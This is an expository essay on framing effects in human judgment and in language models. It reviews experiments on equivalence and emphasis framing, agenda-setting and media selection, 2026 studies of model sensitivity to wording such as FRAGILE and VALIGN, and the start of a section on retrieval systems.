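Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, point out that experimenters cannot implant a bare fact in someone's head. A participant learns the fact because somebody stated it, and that person could have stated it differently. Suppose speakers are more likely to use description A when some condition C holds than when it does not:

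P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

By Bayes' rule, a listener should then think C more probable after hearing A than after hearing the alternative, B. The two descriptions are logically equivalent but carry different information, so a rational listener can respond to them differently if C matters to the decision.

The argument depends on speakers choosing their words in this way. Sher and McKenzie proposed that people tend to mention whichever proportion is higher than they would have expected, and tested this with dice. Each participant rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with five black sides and one white, and would expect mostly black. Others had a die with one black side and five white. Sher and McKenzie had secretly weighted some of the dice so that unexpected results would be common. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of those who had expected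 little black reported that the die "came up black three out of six times", compared with 36% of those who had expected mostly black.

These percentages allow a rough calculation of how much the wording reveals. Suppose a listener knows that one of the two dice came up black three times and white three times, and thinks each die is equally likely to be the one rolled. If the speaker describes the result in terms of black, the listener should be 70% confident that the die has one black side (0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36)).

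Listeners seem to pick up on this. In another experiment, participants had to pour water from a full glass into an empty one and then hand over "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". They handed over the glass that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup, although both glasses fitted either description. Follow-up questions showed that they had not guessed what the experiment was about.

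Earlier work had found that people gave a research team more money when they read its success rate than when they read its failure rate. In a third experiment, Sher and McKenzie reversed the roles and asked participants to describe a team to a supervisor. Some participants read about leading scientists who took on very hard projects, and others read about an incompetent team with the same success rate. Participants were much more likely to give the success rate when describing the leading scientists. A manager who hears a success rate therefore has some reason to think well of the team.

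Information leakage is a good explanation for attribute framing. A doctor who mentions a treatment's mortality rate may be hinting that it is higher than usual, and a patient who doesn't know the usual rate has reason to be wary. The experiments show that people shift in a reasonable direction, but not that they shift by the right amount.

The evidence for leakage is much weaker in the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie showed participants both programs, with each outcome described in full by lives saved and deaths. They asked participants which program they preferred, then had them describe the programs to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure program, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. This difference suggests some leakage, but most participants described the gamble with a mixture of "saved" and "die", which the standard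 problem never does. Sher and McKenzie say they do not know whether leakage is important in this problem. Their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* also leaves the question open for goal framing.

More recent work has tested whether the people who draw these inferences are also the ones whose judgments change. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied sentences such as "Girls do just as well as boys at math", which states that the two groups are equal but uses boys as the standard of comparison. In their first experiment, 597 American adults read a report of equal test scores, worded either this way or with boys and girls swapped, and then had to choose which group was naturally more skilled. Most participants later said the comparison had influenced their answer. Among the 29% who did not, 77% chose boys after reading that girls do as well as boys,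 and 35% chose boys after reading the reverse. The gap was smaller among those who did, with 51% and 29% choosing boys.

Holmes and colleagues also measured how well participants could infer a writer's beliefs from such sentences about two invented peoples, the Balurians and the Arigans. Participants who had chosen the group used as the standard scored 80% on average, and the others scored 70%. The relationship held in a second experiment with groups that have no stereotype about mathematics, such as residents of Montana and Wyoming. Information leakage would predict this result, although a correlation cannot prove that the inference caused the choice.

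Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, concludes that framing effects show human judgment to be adaptive, not simply irrational. That may be fair to readers, but it gives them little protection from a writer who wants to persuade them. In another of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants asked to persuade someone to choose the sure program were more likely to pick the "saved" wording than those asked to promote the gamble. The hospital's enthusiast would write "detected 90% of cases" whether 90% was above or below the usual rate, so the board could learn nothing about the scanner from that choice of words. A board member who took the wording as a sincere hint would be mistaken, though the same inference would be sound with most colleagues.

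### Emphasis framing

The most widely used definition of emphasis framing comes from the political communication scholar Robert Entman. In 1993, he defined framing as selecting some parts of "a perceived reality" and making them prominent in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of a problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. This broad definition covers an article's content as well as its wording, but not agenda-setting, which concerns the topics that the news covers.

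In a 1997 experiment, Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley gave students at Ohio State University a news report about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally on campus. One version had the headline "Ku Klux Klan Tests OSU's Commitment to Free Speech", and the other "Possible Ku Klux Klan Rally Raises Safety Concerns". A few sentences in each report reinforced its headline. Readers of the free-speech version were more willing to tolerate the rally.

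Readers of the safety version also considered public order more important than the other group did, and this difference statistically accounted for their lower tolerance. To check whether the report had merely brought safety to mind, Nelson and colleagues timed how quickly students recognised words such as "danger" and "liberty". Neither version made words related to its theme quicker to recognise. Nelson and colleagues concluded that a frame can change how much a consideration matters to people without making it easier to think of.

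Participants in framing experiments usually read only one side, but in a real political argument they would hear from both. Dennis Chong and James Druckman examined this difference in experiments published in 2007, on a proposal to limit urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They first had other people rate the strength of possible arguments. For the growth proposal, a strong argument in favour was that it would preserve open space, and a strong argument against was its economic cost. A weak argument against was that voters might not be competent to decide the issue.

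Participants then read different combinations of these arguments. A strong frame on its own moved opinion, while a weak one had little effect. A frame's strength mattered much more than how often it was repeated. When participants read strong frames from both sides, the effects largely cancelled, leaving their opinions close to those of people who had read neither. A weak frame could backfire when a strong one opposed it, leaving people further from the weak frame's side than if they had read the strong frame alone.

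Results from meta-analyses of emphasis framing vary widely, partly because they cover different materials. Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner's *Real, but Limited* pooled experiments on political frames and found medium-sized effects on attitudes but negligible effects on political behaviour. Metaphors have much weaker effects. Flusberg and colleagues cite an average *d* of 0.11 for metaphors in political texts, with 0.29 for beliefs and 0.10 for attitudes. Two broader meta-analyses of metaphor found similarly small correlations of 0.07 and 0.09.

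These figures may reflect ordinary persuasion. Michael Cacciatore, Dietram Scheufele and Shanto Iyengar argued in 2016 that emphasis framing has become hard to distinguish from it, and that researchers should return to equivalence framing. In the rally experiment, for example, a student who had not thought about violence learns from the safety version that some people are worried about it. If that student then opposes the rally, the report may simply have given them a reason to. The objection applies even more strongly to Chong and Druckman's materials, because a strong frame in their experiments closely resembles a good argument.

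Nelson and colleagues argue that a frame can be decisive without adding new information, because it changes how relevant people think their existing knowledge is. Their measurements of value fit that account, but someone who had just learned of a danger from the frame would also rate public order as more important. To test whether the frame changed relevance or added information, an experimenter would need readers who already knew everything in both versions.

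In practice, most emphasis frames do some of each, which makes them similar to selection. The version of the scanner memo about waiting times gives readers true facts about waiting and few about money. Readers' conclusions depend on the evidence left out as well as the aspect stressed. Equivalence frames state the same facts and differ only in what readers can infer about the writer.

### Which frames are already neutral

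Removing evaluative language can undo a framing effect only if the effect depends on that language. The materials in the classic experiments differ a good deal in how much their effects depend on it.

| Material | What an editor would remove |
|---|---|
| "200 people will be saved" or "400 people will die" | Nothing |
| Beef that is "75% lean" or "25% fat" | Nothing |
| "Girls do just as well as boys at math" | Nothing |
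| The leaflet on self-examination | Its urging, such as "Don't fail to take advantage"; the statements about finding tumours would stay |
| The headlines about the rally | Very little |
| Crime as a "beast" or a "virus" attacking a city | The metaphor |
| "Illegal aliens" or "noncitizens" | The first label |

The last two rows come from experiments in which wording affected which remedies people proposed for crime and how warmly they felt towards immigrants. In those experiments a loaded word creates the frame, so deleting the word would remove the frame. The first three rows contain no loaded word that an editor could remove. "Saved" and "die" have pleasant and unpleasant associations, but they are also the plain words for what happens to the patients, and an editor who changed "saved" to "survive" would still count only the living.

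An editor could do more to counter the framing effect by stating both halves of the result, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". The effect can shrink, vanish or even reverse depending on which halves the descriptions include. In the hospital memo, the editor could write "detected 90% of cases and missed 10%". An editor can calculate the missing half of a percentage from the half given, but can't recover omitted facts this way, such as facts about cost left out of a memo on waiting times.

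## Framing effects in language models

An experimenter can put the same question to a language model hundreds of times without earlier attempts affecting later ones, which makes framing easier to study in models than in people. But models usually generate each word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature, so two runs of the same prompt can end in different decisions. A changed answer is therefore evidence of framing only if answers change more often between two wordings than between two runs of the same wording. The two wordings also have to state the same facts. Five studies from 2026 meet these conditions to very different degrees.

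### Advice on the same odds

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 dilemmas from healthcare, finance, education and careers, and law. In one, someone asks whether to invest $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. In the gain version, there is a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome. In the loss version, there is a 40% chance that it will not. A third version uses neutral wording. Each dilemma appeared in all three versions at four probabilities of success, from 20% to 80%. The models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated the risk from 1 to 5.

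The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of 6,644 matched sets. In 98.1% of these changes, one of the two answers was "uncertain". The rest, 0.6% of all sets, switched between "yes" and "no". In 1,301 sets, the answer was "uncertain" under gain wording and "no" under loss wording, and in another 681 it changed from "yes" to "uncertain". Together these account for 92% of the changes, so when the recommendation changed, it was nearly always less favourable under loss wording.

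GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation in 63.3% of its sets, and the other six models did so in 22% to 33%. Loss wording also raised the models' risk ratings, by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% and by 0.11 when it was 80%. Three human raters who did not know which wording had produced which answer agreed that the answers to the loss wording made the proposed action sound riskier.

To measure ordinary variation, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the dilemmas in a conversational style and ran them repeatedly on three of the models. Two runs gave different answers 7.1% of the time when the wording was the same and 34.3% of the time when it differed. The temperature was set to 0, which minimizes randomness, so a chatbot at a higher setting would probably vary more between runs of the same wording.

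The two versions in this study are exact complements that differ only in a number and the word "not", so neither contains evaluative language that the other lacks. They may still suggest different things about the user. Someone who mentions the chance of failure may be worried about it, so a more cautious reply could be reasonable if the wording leaks information in this way. Most of the dilemmas also have no correct answer, so the experiment shows that the advice is inconsistent but not which advice is worse.

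### Reading more before choosing

A short question gives a model little to go on besides its wording. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested whether framing matters less when the model can read more first. They wrote four scenarios, about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each put 600 people, 600 units, 600 hectares or $600,000 at risk. The safe option saved a third of the total, and the gamble saved either all or none of it. Every scenario had a gain version and a loss version.

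Before choosing, a model could read up to a set number of cards from a group of seven, which covered matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. Six models made 11,519 choices in all. The table gives the framing gap, which is the percentage of choices that were for the safe option under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
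|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Seventeen of the 18 gaps with cards were smaller than the same model's gap without cards. But only two were small enough for Chandramouli and Gernand to be confident that the true gap was under 10 points, the threshold in their analysis plan. With GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, the gap grew again as the limit rose from two cards to four.

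This table is not good evidence that information weakens framing, because the cards could have narrowed the gap in other ways. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, which gave the models a reason to choose the safe option whatever the wording. With cards, the models already chose the safe option 96% to 100% of the time under gain wording, so a push towards safety would mainly raise the figure under loss wording. The cards also described outcomes both as kept and as lost, so a model that opened the right two saw both framings. The prompts differed too, because models answered in one step without cards and in two steps with them.

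The gain and loss versions were equivalent, except that the outbreak versions mentioned only the people saved or only the deaths, as in the classic disease problem. With cards, most of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the version about deaths. They chose the safe option in 73% and 66% of those runs, respectively, and in at least 96.7% of runs in every other scenario. The classic problem may have been in the models' training data, or the mention of deaths may have affected their choices, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

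Each model received every version 30 times at each card limit, at a temperature of 1, so chance cannot explain gaps of 27 points or more. But the gap without cards also depended heavily on wording, varying by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, across the original scenarios and two paraphrases of them. A figure such as Llama 4 Maverick's 79 could therefore be quite different for another set of prompts.

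### A vote worded in two ways

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to imagine taking part in a life-or-death vote in which everyone chooses A or B. People who choose A always survive, and people who choose B die if B gets less than half the votes. Models chose B in 4.3% of trials when the prompt described the vote in terms of the individual voter's survival, and in 68.8% when it described what would happen after a majority for A or for B.

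Some model families reversed their choices almost completely. Mistral's models chose A in 59 of 60 trials under the first wording and B in all 60 under the second. Claude models gave no usable answer in more than a quarter of trials, but every usable answer was A under the first wording and B under the second. DeepSeek's models moved only from 25% to 35%, a change that was not statistically significant.

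Wang and Zhang call the two prompts logically equivalent. The rules are the same, except that the second prompt does not say what happens in a tie, but the prompts state different parts of those rules. The first includes the sentence "If you choose option A, you will survive." Readers of the second have to infer that, but they are told that everyone will survive if more than half choose B, which readers of the first have to infer. The experiment therefore varies selection as well as framing. A model that relied only on what the prompt stated would have good reason to choose A with the first prompt and B with the second.

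Random variation between runs was probably small, since each prompt was run 20 times on each model at a temperature of 0.1 and several model families gave almost unanimous answers. But each framing had only one wording. Given how much paraphrasing changed the results in the card study, some of the 64.5-point difference may be due to the specific wording rather than the framing.

### Reasoning and conversational models

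In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between simple gambles. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems such as mathematics step by step, were hardly affected by the order of the options or by whether they were worded as gains or losses. Conversational models, which mostly answer directly, were sensitive to both. Comparisons between pairs of open models that differed in their training suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused the difference.

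However, the gain and loss versions in this experiment described different outcomes, rather than the same outcome in two ways. In one pair, the gain version offered a choice between an 80% chance of winning $5,000 and a certain gain of $3,500, while the loss version offered a choice between an 80% chance of losing $5,000 and a certain loss of $3,500. Winning $3,500 leaves someone in a very different position from losing it, so a sensible person may well choose differently in the two versions.

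The measure allows for this. If *p* is the share of runs in which a model chooses a particular option, such as the gamble, then

frame consistency = 1 − average of |*p*(gain) − (1 − *p*(loss))|

A model gets the full score of 1 if its preference reverses exactly when wins become losses. A chooser who goes by the average payoff should reverse this way, taking the gamble when it wins $4,000 on average and avoiding it when it loses that much. But the person described by prospect theory also reverses, by taking the sure win and gambling on the loss, and would get the full score too. The score therefore doesn't distinguish the classic human pattern from perfect calculation. This may be why Ge and colleagues found, to their surprise, that people were much less sensitive to framing than conversational models.

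The experiment does show that reasoning models calculate. Across all the questions, the choices of the leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a chooser who always took the higher average payoff, while the correlations for the leading conversational models stayed below 0.5. The split remained when the researchers resampled the ten runs per condition, so ordinary variation is unlikely to explain it. But the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, and arithmetic could identify the better option in each. In the disease problem both programs save 200 people on average, so a model that calculated perfectly would still have to choose on some other basis.

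Advice is a harder test because the user supplies a probability but no values to multiply it by. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both reason before answering, changed their recommendation in 33.4% and 32.6% of sets, about as often as the average model. Ge and colleagues had found Gemini 2.5 Pro to be among the models insensitive to framing. Its rate was lower, at 14.1%, in the smaller test with conversational prompts.

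The voting study provides some evidence that reasoning reduces the framing effect without removing it. When models produced a visible reasoning trace, the share choosing B rose from 0.3% under the first wording to 25.4% under the second. Without a trace, it rose from 5.4% to 81.1%. Wang and Zhang treat this comparison as exploratory, and the two groups may contain different models. So the claim that reasoning models resist framing holds for gambles with a calculable answer but has much less support elsewhere.

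### FRAGILE and its paraphrase baseline

These experiments use brief, artificial questions. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, built a benchmark called FRAGILE from 24,070 longer cases: moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. Each case has two options. A model first decides on the original text, and then decides again after a rewrite that favours the option it rejected. There are three kinds of rewrite:

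- Value-tinted narration retells the situation so that it brings out a value, such as security or independence, that supports the rejected option.
- Temporal slice describes the rejected option in short-term language, such as "this week", and the preferred option in long-term language, such as "in the long run".
- Narrative vividness turns the rejected option into a concrete action scene and leaves the preferred option alone.

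The main measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = number of cases in which the decision changes ÷ total number of cases

Each decision is the majority of ten answers at a temperature of 0.7. Hwang and colleagues report an average flip rate of 28.6%, which is also the overall rate for Llama 3.1 8B, one of their three main models. The other two, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, had rates of 21.9% and 32.3%.

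These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, because small models change their decisions after almost any rewording. The researchers therefore also tested paraphrases that kept the same framing, which they made by translating the text into another language and back.

| Flip rate after framing / after paraphrase | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9% / 18.0% | 36.3% / 21.4% | 47.2% / 21.5% |
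| Temporal slice | 30.2% / 23.3% | 23.0% / 15.9% | 37.9% / 19.8% |
| Narrative vividness | 17.4% / 18.5% | 8.6% / 11.3% | 14.0% / 14.0% |

Llama's paraphrase rates average about 20%, so any rewording might produce about two-thirds of the 28.6%. Value-tinted narration adds 15 to 26 percentage points to the paraphrase baseline, temporal slice adds 7 to 18, and vividness adds nothing. The baseline already includes the variation between runs of the same prompt, so it is a stricter test than repeating the question.

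Counting flips understates the difference between paraphrasing and value-tinted narration. Paraphrases mostly flipped decisions on which Llama was nearly undecided, and only 3.9% of cases combined a flip with a large shift in the model's probabilities. Under value-tinted narration, the figure was 20.9% or 30.5% (the paper gives both). This is good evidence that value-tinted narration affects the model's decisions more than rewording alone does.

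### How much of FRAGILE is neutral

The framing with the largest effect is also the least neutral. In one of the paper's examples, the original says that sacrificing a child could prevent a disaster that might end civilisation. The value-tinted version calls the sacrifice "the singular, guaranteed path" and adds, "The weight of this existential threat is now undeniable." A tone filter would remove much of this emotional and urgent wording. The example still received full marks for quality, because the language model that checked the rewrites was instructed to expect value-laden wording and to penalise only open advocacy or changed facts.

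Some rewrites also change what the reader learns. In another example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A moderator who read only the second description would not know that anyone considered the post harmful, so they could reasonably be more willing to leave it up.

Temporal slice is calmer in tone, but its short-term and long-term versions don't always mean the same thing. One option in the paper spends public money on a community's "immediate needs", and its long-term version spends it on "enduring needs", which is a different policy. Short-term phrases such as "right now" can also express urgency, although "this week" usually doesn't. The problem is most serious in triage, where the urgency of treatment is a medical fact that may properly decide the case. Llama's flip rate in triage was 78.8% for temporal slice, compared with 42.2% after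 paraphrasing.

Narrative vividness comes closest to keeping the facts fixed. For example, a clerk who "hands you an alert" becomes one who "snaps an alert into your hands", a change an editor might accept. This is the framing that affected flip rates no more than a paraphrase did.

FRAGILE is therefore strong evidence that loaded retellings sway small models, but only weak evidence about the effect of neutral wording. Hwang and colleagues did not test the value-tinted versions with the evaluative words removed, so nobody knows how much of the extra 15 to 26 points would remain. The advice study is much better evidence that plain wording can change a model's answer.

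### Attempts to reduce the effect

Restating the facts worked best in the advice study. Zhang and colleagues replaced the gain or loss statement with one that gave both probabilities, 60% for a positive outcome and 40% against. Changes of recommendation fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the rate at which the models' answers changed when the same prompt was repeated. This was almost inevitable, because the restatement makes the gain and loss versions identical, so the model receives the same prompt twice. The experiment does not test whether a system could reliably find and complete such statements in documents not written to a template.

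Telling the model to identify both probabilities itself and disregard the phrasing was less effective, leaving the rate at 22.8%.

Several remedies appeared to increase the overall flip rate on FRAGILE. An instruction to evaluate objectively raised it to between 50.7% and 53.1% in the three models. Asking for reasoning before the decision raised it further in Qwen, to 58.3%. Retelling the problem in the third person, adding random noise to the model's internal activity, and steering that activity with existing methods also increased flips.

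Some of these increases may not reflect greater sensitivity to framing. Two unrelated sets of answers would differ on half of the decisions, and the rates under the objectivity instruction are near 50% even for vividness, which otherwise has no effect beyond the baseline. Hwang and colleagues note that such prompts also shift the model's original answers. If the researchers compared answers given with the instruction to answers given without it, a change caused by the instruction could look like a framing effect.

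Their own method, VALIGN, works partly inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer of its network represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a change in the text moves the point in some direction. VALIGN uses a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network and has three stages:

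1. Ask the model what values it bases its decisions on, and record the hidden state. After some cleaning, this gives a direction, *w*, that stands for the model's own values.
2. Compare the hidden states for framed and unframed versions of many scenarios. The differences reveal the four directions, *v*₁ to *v*₄, along which temporal and vivid wording moves the model most.
3. When a new question arrives, tell the model to step back from the presentation and use its core values. Then add a multiple of *w* to the hidden state, and remove whatever part of the result lies along the four framing directions.

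If *h* is the original hidden state and α sets the strength of the push towards *w*, the last step is

*h*\* = *h* + α*w*

*h*′ = *h*\* − Σ (*h*\* · *v*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

The second line works like setting a coordinate to zero. If the state were the point (3, 4) and framing moved it only vertically, the result would be (3, 0), and the model could no longer use the vertical position. This also removes any legitimate information stored in that direction, such as how soon a patient needs help.

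VALIGN reduced the overall flip rate from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen. A general instruction to rely on values, placed in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), alone lowered the rates to 20.8%, 21.0% and 22.0%. The hidden-state part of VALIGN therefore reduced the flip rate much further in Llama but very little in Qwen. The paper also reports a fall from 86.1% to 38.2% in a much larger Llama model, but it is hard to explain why that model's starting rate is three times the smaller one's.

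VALIGN made decisions steadier, but not always more accurate. On triage cases with a known answer, it raised accuracy in all three models by 0.2 to 8.2 percentage points, but only to between 46% and 54%. On conflicts between obligations, Qwen's accuracy rose by up to 16.5 points, while Llama's fell by 4.9 to 14.3 points. Mistral's fell by 18.8 points on the value-tinted versions, to 42.1%.

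## Choosing which facts and topics are reported

Readers rarely consider a subject that nobody has raised. If every document the hospital board reads is about waiting times, the scanner's price may never come up, however fairly each document is worded. Communication researchers have studied this kind of selection in the news since the late 1960s and distinguish two effects. In agenda-setting, coverage influences which issues people consider important. In priming, it influences the standards people use to judge something, usually a political leader.

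Suppose a voter gives the president 3 out of 10 on defence and 7 out of 10 on the economy. If the economy counts for 80% of the voter's overall verdict and defence for 20%, the president scores 6.2. After a month of news about defence, the voter may give the same two marks but count defence for 60%, and the president's score falls to 4.6.

### News coverage and public concern

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw ran the first well-known test of agenda-setting during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and measured how much attention the news media serving the town gave each issue. The two sets of priorities matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. They argued in their 1972 paper that readers learn an issue's importance from how much a story says about it and where the story appears. Most later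 studies making similar comparisons have found correlations of 0.5 or more.

A correlation between news coverage and public concern does not show which causes the other. Editors may cover what their readers already worry about, or events may drive both. When prices rise quickly, newspapers report on inflation, but shoppers would worry about it even if they read no newspapers. Studies that follow coverage and opinion over several years can show which changed first, but they cannot fully rule out a common cause.

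Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, avoided the problem by editing the news. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 to watch what seemed to be recordings of the previous evening's network news on four consecutive days. The researchers had cut some stories and inserted real ones from an archive. Participants rated the importance of eight national problems the day before the first broadcast and the day after the last.

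In the first experiment, 13 people saw four stories, totalling 18 minutes, about weaknesses in American defence, and 15 people saw none. Defence rose from sixth to second place in the first group's ranking of problems and did not move in the other group's. In the second experiment, three groups of 14 or 15 people each saw heavy coverage of one of three problems and no coverage of the other two. In the table, the change in importance is how many points a group's final rating of a problem, on a scale from 4 to 20, was above the rating predicted from its first one. The correlations are between people's opinion of how former President Jimmy Carter had handled the problem and their opinion of his overall performance.

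| Problem | Coverage | Change in importance, with coverage / without (two groups) | Correlation, with coverage / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 5 stories, 17 minutes | 0.76 / −0.34 and −0.44 | 0.88 / 0.53 |
| Pollution | 5 stories, 15 minutes | 1.53 / −0.23 and −0.71 | 0.63 / 0.42 |
| Inflation | 8 stories, 21 minutes | 0.11 / −0.06 and −0.11 | 0.63 / 0.39 |

The changes for defence and pollution were statistically significant. Inflation had little room to rise, because participants rated it 18.5 out of 20 at the start. The correlations fit priming, since each problem seems to have counted for more in participants' judgment of Carter when the news had covered it. But the groups were so small that the evidence for priming is much weaker than the evidence for agenda-setting. A correlation of 0.63 among 15 people is compatible with a true value from about 0.15 to 0.87.

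The inserted stories also gave people information about the topic. Those on defence all described American weakness, and one reported that Soviet tanks and conventional forces were superior. Someone who learns this has a good reason to consider defence more important. However, Iyengar and colleagues found that people who remembered more of the stories had not changed their views more, which counts against a simple learning explanation. The people who changed their views least had argued with the stories in their own minds, and most of them knew a lot about politics.

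King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, ran a much larger experiment outside the laboratory. Over several years they persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to take part. For each test, two to five outlets agreed to write about a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or water. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar and randomly chose one of them for the articles to appear in. They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016.

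On the first day after publication, there were 19.4% more Twitter posts about the policy area than there would otherwise have been. Over the week, the articles led to about 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of an average day's posts or 10.4% of the week's. The balance of opinion in the posts also shifted 2.3 percentage points in the direction of the articles. The randomisation makes this strong evidence that coverage causes public discussion. It is less direct evidence about belief, because people can post about water without thinking it more important than before, and the balance may have shifted only because different people posted.

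### Field studies of selective coverage

Outlets can also select facts within a topic. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla call one form of this partisan coverage filtering, in which a network reports mainly the information that helps its own side. They tested its effects by paying regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News to watch CNN. The experiment later appeared as *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) describes the results in the paper's first draft.

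The 763 participants watched about 14 hours of Fox a week. Broockman and Kalla offered 304 of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN instead during September 2020, and checked with weekly quizzes that they did. This group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. That month, Fox concentrated on racial protests and played down the pandemic. According to Broockman, Fox told its viewers essentially nothing about infection rates being much higher in the United States than in other countries. CNN concentrated on the severity of the pandemic and President Trump's handling of it.

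Three days after the month ended, the paid group considered Covid-19 a more serious threat than the unpaid group did, and was far less likely to consider Fox's main subjects important. Its members were also more supportive of voting by mail and more critical of Trump. But their attitudes to policing, race and climate change had hardly changed, and they trusted Joe Biden and liked CNN no more than before. Two months later, most had gone back to Fox and the differences between the groups had almost disappeared.

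The paid viewers also became more likely to agree that Fox would not cover a mistake by Trump. They seem to have noticed the selection once they could compare two channels, whereas many of Enke's participants overlooked the hidden numbers.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of selection, because CNN and Fox also differ in tone, presenters and guests. It also doesn't show that one channel is accurate and the other is not. Broockman and Kalla wrote, in a passage quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, that they do not assume either network is more objective, and that they would have paid CNN viewers to watch Fox if a Democrat had been in the White House.

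Other evidence suggests that news affects factual knowledge more than political views. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with the German news site Focus Online, each with 3,251 to 4,296 participants. True and false versions of the news had large effects on participants' factual knowledge but almost none on their political attitudes and policy preferences, at least in the short term. The experiments compared true news with false news, so a selection of true stories might have different effects.

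A small effect on each reader can add up if a story reaches enough people. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (2024), by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, estimates this combined effect for posts about Covid-19 vaccines. It compares posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false with unflagged posts that still encouraged doubt about vaccines. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* gives an example of each: a post claiming that the vaccine contains tracking microchips, and a factual article about a healthy young person who died after vaccination.

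The researchers defined a post's impact as follows:

impact = number of people who saw it × average effect on those who saw it

"Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook" reports experiments with 18,725 participants that measured how posts changed people's intention to get vaccinated. The study then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links on about 233 million American Facebook users. Seeing a post flagged as false lowered people's intentions more than seeing an unflagged vaccine-skeptical post did. But far more people saw the unflagged posts, so their estimated total impact was 46 times as large.

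An exploratory calculation in the study suggests that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if nobody had seen the sceptical posts. This estimate is much less certain than the ranking of the two kinds of post, because it requires converting predicted intentions into actual vaccinations. Facebook limits the spread of posts that fact-checkers flag, so the ratio of 46 partly reflects moderation and could be much lower on a platform without it.

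"Unflagged" also covers more than accurate, neutral reporting. MIT Sloan (2024) describes the posts as misleading content, much of it from mainstream news outlets, and a true story can have an alarming headline. Still, according to VaccineNation's summary of the study, the best predictor of how much a post reduced people's intention to get vaccinated was how strongly it implied that vaccines endanger health. A report of one death implies such a danger however plainly the journalist writes it. The millions of people who had no serious reaction aren't news, so readers learn about the death without the number they need to judge the risk.

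### What corresponds to an agenda in a retrieval system

When an administrator asks an AI assistant about the scanner, the question sets the broad topic. The retriever, the part of a RAG system that picks the documents, determines which aspects of that topic the model reads about. If it returns eight documents on waiting times and one on cost, the model has much more material on waiting, which corresponds to agenda-setting. Priming corresponds to the next step, in which the model bases its recommendation mainly on how well the scanner reduces waiting.

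The comparison with newspapers has limits. Regular newspaper readers develop a sense of what matters over years, and other sources can correct it. A model usually begins each conversation with no memory of other searches, so the retrieved documents may be all it has beyond its training. But it may know from training that hospitals should ask about cost, and it could raise the question even if no document does.

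The wording of a search can also affect the selection. To study how models handle groups of conflicting documents, Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected web documents on disputed yes-or-no questions, such as "Is nuclear power considered renewable?" Naphade searched Google twice for each question, once with the claim stated as true and once as false, and took up to ten results from each search. Even then, 313 of the 1,948 original questions had no usable document for one of the two answers. Naphade dropped them, leaving 1,635 questions and 15,058 documents in the final collection, GroupQA. An ordinary user searches once and may not notice that one side is missing.

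### How models combine groups of documents

Each GroupQA question has about nine documents, split almost equally between those supporting "yes" and those supporting "no". For each document, the model sees only the paragraph most relevant to the question. Two language models labelled each document by the answer it supported, and Naphade discarded the neutral ones.

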